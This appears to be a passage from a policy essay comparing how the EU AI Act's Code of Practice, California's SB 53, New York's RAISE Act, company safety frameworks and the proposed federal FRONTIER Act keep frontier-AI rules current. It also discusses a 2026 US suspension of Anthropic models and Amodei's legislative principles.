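Writing the Code quickly made it easier for lobbyists to influence, or at least easier to suspect of lobbyists' influence, as complaints from members of the European Parliament showed in spring 2025. The final text still includes harmful manipulation among the four risks that signatories must always assess. Signing is voluntary. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed the whole Code, xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused to sign.

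The Act requires the AI Office to encourage and facilitate updates to the Code "as appropriate", especially as standards emerge, but sets no interval. The fastest updates happen in companies' own safety frameworks, which the Code's signatories commit to write, keep at the state of the art and reassess at least once a year. The Act sets the duty, the Code specifies what a framework must cover, and the company supplies the thresholds and tests. A company can therefore adopt a new testing method without waiting for EU officials.

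### California and New York

The two American states leave out the middle document. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large frontier developers to describe in a framework how they approach ten subjects, including risk thresholds, cybersecurity and the internal use of models (AGORA, *California SB 53*, 2025). Legislators introduced the bill on 7 January 2025, the governor signed it on 29 September, and it took effect in January 2026. No other design in this comparison produced a binding duty so quickly. The law had technical content to work with almost at once because the main developers already had frameworks.

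A developer must review its framework at least once a year and update it "as appropriate". If it materially changes the framework, it must publish the new text and a justification within 30 days. It also must not make materially false or misleading statements about whether it is following the framework, unless they were reasonable and made in good faith.

New York's RAISE Act copies these rules. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the original in December 2025 and an amended version on 27 March 2026. Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) describes the amended version as closely tracking California's law. The section on frameworks takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1421*, and has the same yearly review and 30-day deadline. But New York's developers must describe "in detail" how they "handle" each subject,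 while California's must describe how they "approach" it. New York has also given the job to an office in its Department of Financial Services, according to the amendment's text on the New York State Senate's website.

The yearly review is easy to satisfy, because a developer can look at an 18-month-old framework, decide that it is still good enough and leave it unchanged. The duty to justify changes is more useful. If SB 53 had applied to version 2.2 of Anthropic's framework, Anthropic would have had until 13 June 2025 to publish its reason for the narrower standard in the insider footnote. Critics could then have examined that reason, but possibly not until three weeks after the launch of Claude Opus 4.

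Anthropic might also have replied that the change was too small to count. SB 53 doesn't define a material modification, so the developer makes the first judgement, and Anthropic called version 2.2 a "minor revision". The law also lets a developer loosen its framework if it publishes a reason, and a wish to stay competitive would satisfy the wording.

California's procedure for updating the definitions in its frontier AI law, SB 53, is slower. The law covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and its main duties fall on developers with over $500 million in yearly revenue. By 1 January 2027, and every year after, the state's Department of Technology must recommend whether to change these definitions. The legislature would then have to pass an amendment to make any change. SB 53 took almost nine months from introduction to signature.

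### Two documents at each company

Both laws apply their rules to the framework a developer publishes to comply, but neither requires that framework to be the policy the company relies on most. OpenAI and Anthropic have each used that freedom.

OpenAI uses its Frontier Governance Framework of May 2026 for both SB 53 and the EU Code, and will assess it at least every 12 months. The company's legal department oversees updates, and material updates go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board and to the board of OpenAI Ireland.

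On biological, chemical and cyber risks, the document's upper two tiers repeat the High and Critical thresholds of the Preparedness Framework almost word for word. This is the best evidence for critics' objection that such laws adopt a company's wording. California's legislature openly drew the idea from voluntary frameworks, which it described in its findings in AGORA as an existing "industry best practice". Its only complaint was that not every developer's reporting is consistent and sufficient. A threshold that OpenAI's staff chose in 2025 now has legal consequences, though no public body decided that it was the right one.

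The laws did change some of the content. The new document uses California's definition of catastrophe, which starts at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from one incident, far below the harm the Preparedness Framework addresses. It also covers manipulation again, because the EU Code requires signatories to assess it, but OpenAI has not yet written tiers for that risk. OpenAI calls its approach to manipulation "exploratory" and thinks monitoring after release will usually work better than testing before it.

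Anthropic keeps two documents partly because of definitions. Its Responsible Scaling Policy uses "catastrophic risk" in its plain meaning, for existential threats and the destabilization of global systems, and leaves the statutory definitions to separate compliance frameworks. That seems sensible, since a policy that had to follow every state's definition would soon be hard to read. But Nathan Calvin, the AI policy advocate, complains in a post that Mowshowitz reprints that Anthropic's compliance framework has no binding provisions on internal deployment. SB 53 requires a developer to describe how it manages the risks of internal use, which a developer can do without committing to much.

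The arrangement also weakens SB 53's requirement that companies explain changes. Anthropic ended its commitment to pause in February 2026, when SB 53 was already in force, but it made the change in its voluntary document, so the rule did not apply. It published its reasons anyway, as its own policy requires. OpenAI can likewise rewrite its Preparedness Framework without having to explain each change to California.

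This freedom has limits. OpenAI promises to keep the Frontier Governance Framework up to date with its actual procedures, and refers readers to an appendix of the Preparedness Framework for details of how it approves releases. If the company loosened a threshold in the voluntary Preparedness Framework but not in the legal document, the two would contradict each other, and a prosecutor could ask which one the staff were following. If it changed both, it would have to justify the change within 30 days.

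Defenders of these laws can also point out that a company risks a penalty, and not just embarrassment, if it ignores a framework the state can enforce. But that risk also gives the company's lawyers a reason to make the framework vague. Anthropic's old policy contained exact numbers and hard commitments when nobody could fine the company for missing them. Its lawyers would probably be less willing to include them in a document written for the attorney general.

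A better reply is to have the state set minimum content. In May 2026 Senator Andrew Gounardes introduced a bill to do this in New York. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) would require the new state office to adopt minimum standards for developers' frameworks by 1 July 2028, consult developers, academics and civil society on them, and review them every year. Companies would still write their own frameworks, but they would have to meet these standards, which officials could raise. The drawback is that, even if the bill passed, developers would have no minimum standards to meet for the first 18 months of the RAISE Act.

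### Three weeks in June

The US government showed that a state can move much faster when it used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models on 12 June 2026. Anthropic restored them 19 days later, on 1 July, and neither side had to wait for a committee or a consultation.

The government could act within days because it already had a broad legal power, which Congress had created for other purposes. In that sense the case resembles the European and Californian designs, which also rest on a durable law. But the government had published no accompanying technical standard to define which abilities were unacceptable or which safeguards would be enough.

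Because of that omission, a developer about to release a similar model couldn't tell whether it would be next, or what to fix to avoid it. Outsiders couldn't judge whether the withdrawal was justified, or whether the models were any safer on 1 July than on 12 June. An official could also have used the same power in the same way to punish a company or favour its rival. A published test would help even if no official did this.

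A few days of secrecy may be defensible if the danger is a specific flaw that attackers could exploit, but secrecy about the general conditions under which a government will block a model is much harder to defend.

### When the detail doesn't arrive

Technical detail left to a later document can also stall, as Europe's standards did. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) raises this problem in its comments on a proposed federal framework for frontier AI. The proposal relies on measurements of loss of control, self-improvement and weapons capability, but there are no agreed methods for making them. CAISI, the federal AI standards centre, would develop the methods later with the companies it measures. The proposal also does not define "severe risk", a term central to several of its provisions.

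The institute compares this with a 2022 law on reporting cyber incidents at critical infrastructure. Congress left important terms to be defined later, and four years on it is still not settled which incidents companies must report. The precedent is worrying because a cyber incident is much easier to define than a loss of control over an AI system.

One remedy is to make the duty binding whether or not the document is ready. The EU did this for providers of general-purpose models, who had to comply from August 2025 with or without a Code. That gave the drafters a deadline and the companies a reason to want the Code finished. The EU wasn't prepared to do the same for high-risk systems, probably because thousands of ordinary businesses would have had to interpret the Act on their own. A frontier developer with its own safety staff and billions in revenue has a weaker case for being allowed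 to wait.

Another remedy is to name a backup author. The AI Act lets the Commission write "common specifications" itself if harmonised standards are late. The Commission asked for a postponement instead, so naming a backup helps little if that body is unwilling to write the specifications.

A third option is to publish a rough version first, as TC260 did for generative AI with TC260-003. A regulator could do the same for frontier models by publishing a list of tests marked as provisional, then replacing it when somebody finds better ones. Companies would complain about changing their methods, but Anthropic and OpenAI already change theirs every few months.

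### The FRONTIER Act

The most detailed federal proposal is the FRONTIER Act, which Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced in the House with four colleagues on 23 July 2026. Obernolte said that Congress must make sure "our regulatory framework keeps pace" (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). OpenAI supports the bill's independent audits (CBS News, *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*).

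The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would create an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security to write the detail. Developers would still write their own frameworks, under much the same 30-day rule on justifying changes as in California. The main updating provisions are these:

| Subject | Who updates it | How often |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum requirements for developers' frameworks | Under Secretary | First version within 180 days, then a review at least yearly |
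| A developer's own framework | The developer | Review at least yearly |
| Which changes to a framework count as material | Under Secretary | Criteria within 180 days |
| Thresholds for which models and companies the law covers | Under Secretary | Review at least every two years |
| Methods for judging whether risks are acceptable | Licensed private verifiers | Continuously, under an approved plan |

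This would fill two of California's gaps, since officials would set a minimum and define "material". But it would take a while. If the bill became law on 1 March 2027, the minimum requirements would be due on 28 August, and existing large developers would have until 1 March 2028 to publish frameworks that met them. The first yearly review would follow that summer. Each regulation would also need public notice and comment, where American agencies often fall behind. At METR's faster doubling rate, the length of the tasks that models can complete doubles about four times in a year.

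The bill's most original part concerns private verifiers, which it calls independent verification organizations. Developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would each have to hire one. To get a licence, a verifier would have to explain how it would keep its benchmarks and methods up to date, and the Under Secretary would have to revoke the licence if technology made those methods obsolete. This may be the bill's best answer to the pacing problem, because the duty to keep up would fall on a body that can change a test without a rulemaking and could lose its business if it falls behind.

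It has two weaknesses. Each developer hires its own verifier, so a lenient one might attract more customers, although the bill has rules on conflicts of interest and requires yearly reports to Congress on the verifiers' independence. Verifiers would also have to judge whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risks, and although that wording will not go out of date, two honest verifiers could easily disagree about it.

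The coverage provision is more plainly flawed because the Under Secretary may raise the thresholds for computing power, revenue and spending but may not lower them. Yet the bill requires the Under Secretary to consider more efficient algorithms and hardware, which let developers build dangerous models with less computing power. If a model trained with 10²⁵ operations became as capable as today's best, Congress would have to pass another law to cover it.

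The bill would also regulate the kind of power that the government used in June. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), the Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. If the danger left no time for notice, the Secretary could immediately issue a provisional order, which would expire after 45 days. A final order would require a written finding and would last 90 days unless the Secretary made a new finding. The Secretary would have to state the basis for every order and the conditions for lifting it. The developer could request a quick hearing, where the Secretary would have to justify the decision.

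A 19-day suspension would fit within a provisional order, so these rules needn't have slowed the government down in June. Under them, Anthropic would have known what it had to do to get its models back. The bill makes this procedure the only way for federal officials to restrict a model because of imminent catastrophic risk, but an administration could still cite another ground, such as ordinary export policy.

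Critics will object most to the section on state law. It would stop states from imposing new obligations on catastrophic-risk transparency, audits and incident reporting, and the summary names SB 53 and the RAISE Act among its targets. It would also override New York's proposed minimum standards. A June draft would have overridden state laws for only three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), but the summary of the July bill has no such limit. The limit would have given Congress a reason to revisit the subject. Without it, a federal law that became outdated would also block states from adopting better rules.

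### Amodei's principles and the next Congress

Amodei published what he called an early outline of frontier legislation on 30 November 2026. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, sets out its five principles:

1. Developers would assess the risks whenever they begin training a new frontier model or start using one internally, and would disclose serious incidents.
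2. Government agencies or licensed organisations would test frontier models, and the government could block their training, internal use or release.
3. Every frontier company would give embedded evaluators roughly the access of an employee.
4. A speed limit would prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement, perhaps through a waiting period before a much more capable model could work on its successors.
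5. Legislation would moderate how fast capabilities advance across the industry.

The first three suit a law that leaves out technical detail. They specify who must examine a model and when, and the testers can change their methods as the science improves. Embedded evaluators would also notice an outdated rule sooner than an official who reads a yearly report.

The last two are harder to write this way. Someone has to decide when a model has "significantly greater capabilities" than its predecessor, and Anthropic has needed several attempts to define a doubling in the pace of its own research. A legislature could set the length of the waiting period and leave the measurement to a regulator, but most of the dispute would then be about the measurement.

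Amodei wants decisions to block a model to follow a well-defined administrative process, to avoid "arbitrary, secretive judgement calls". After June, Anthropic has an obvious interest in such a process, though the argument also holds for its competitors. Some critics are suspicious because of the company's earlier lobbying. A draft bill that Anthropic shared with Congress leaked in the autumn, and Calvin said the bill would make it enormously hard for the executive branch to block a company's systems. Mowshowitz describes the draft as a variation on the FRONTIER Act, stronger in some places and weaker in others, and doubts it would be better than nothing because it would override so much state law.

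None of this is close to becoming law. House committees cleared 11 AI bills over the summer, but none had reached the floor by 17 September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Any bill that hasn't passed when the current Congress ends in early January will lapse, including the FRONTIER Act. Democrats will then control both chambers. Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, has already published principles that include a federal role in testing (Roll Call, 2026, *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework*). Steven Cohen of Columbia University told Stanton he expects the Trump administration to veto whatever the Democrats pass.

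If the sponsors reintroduce the FRONTIER Act in January, they could at least fix its coverage rule by letting the Under Secretary lower the thresholds as well as raise them.
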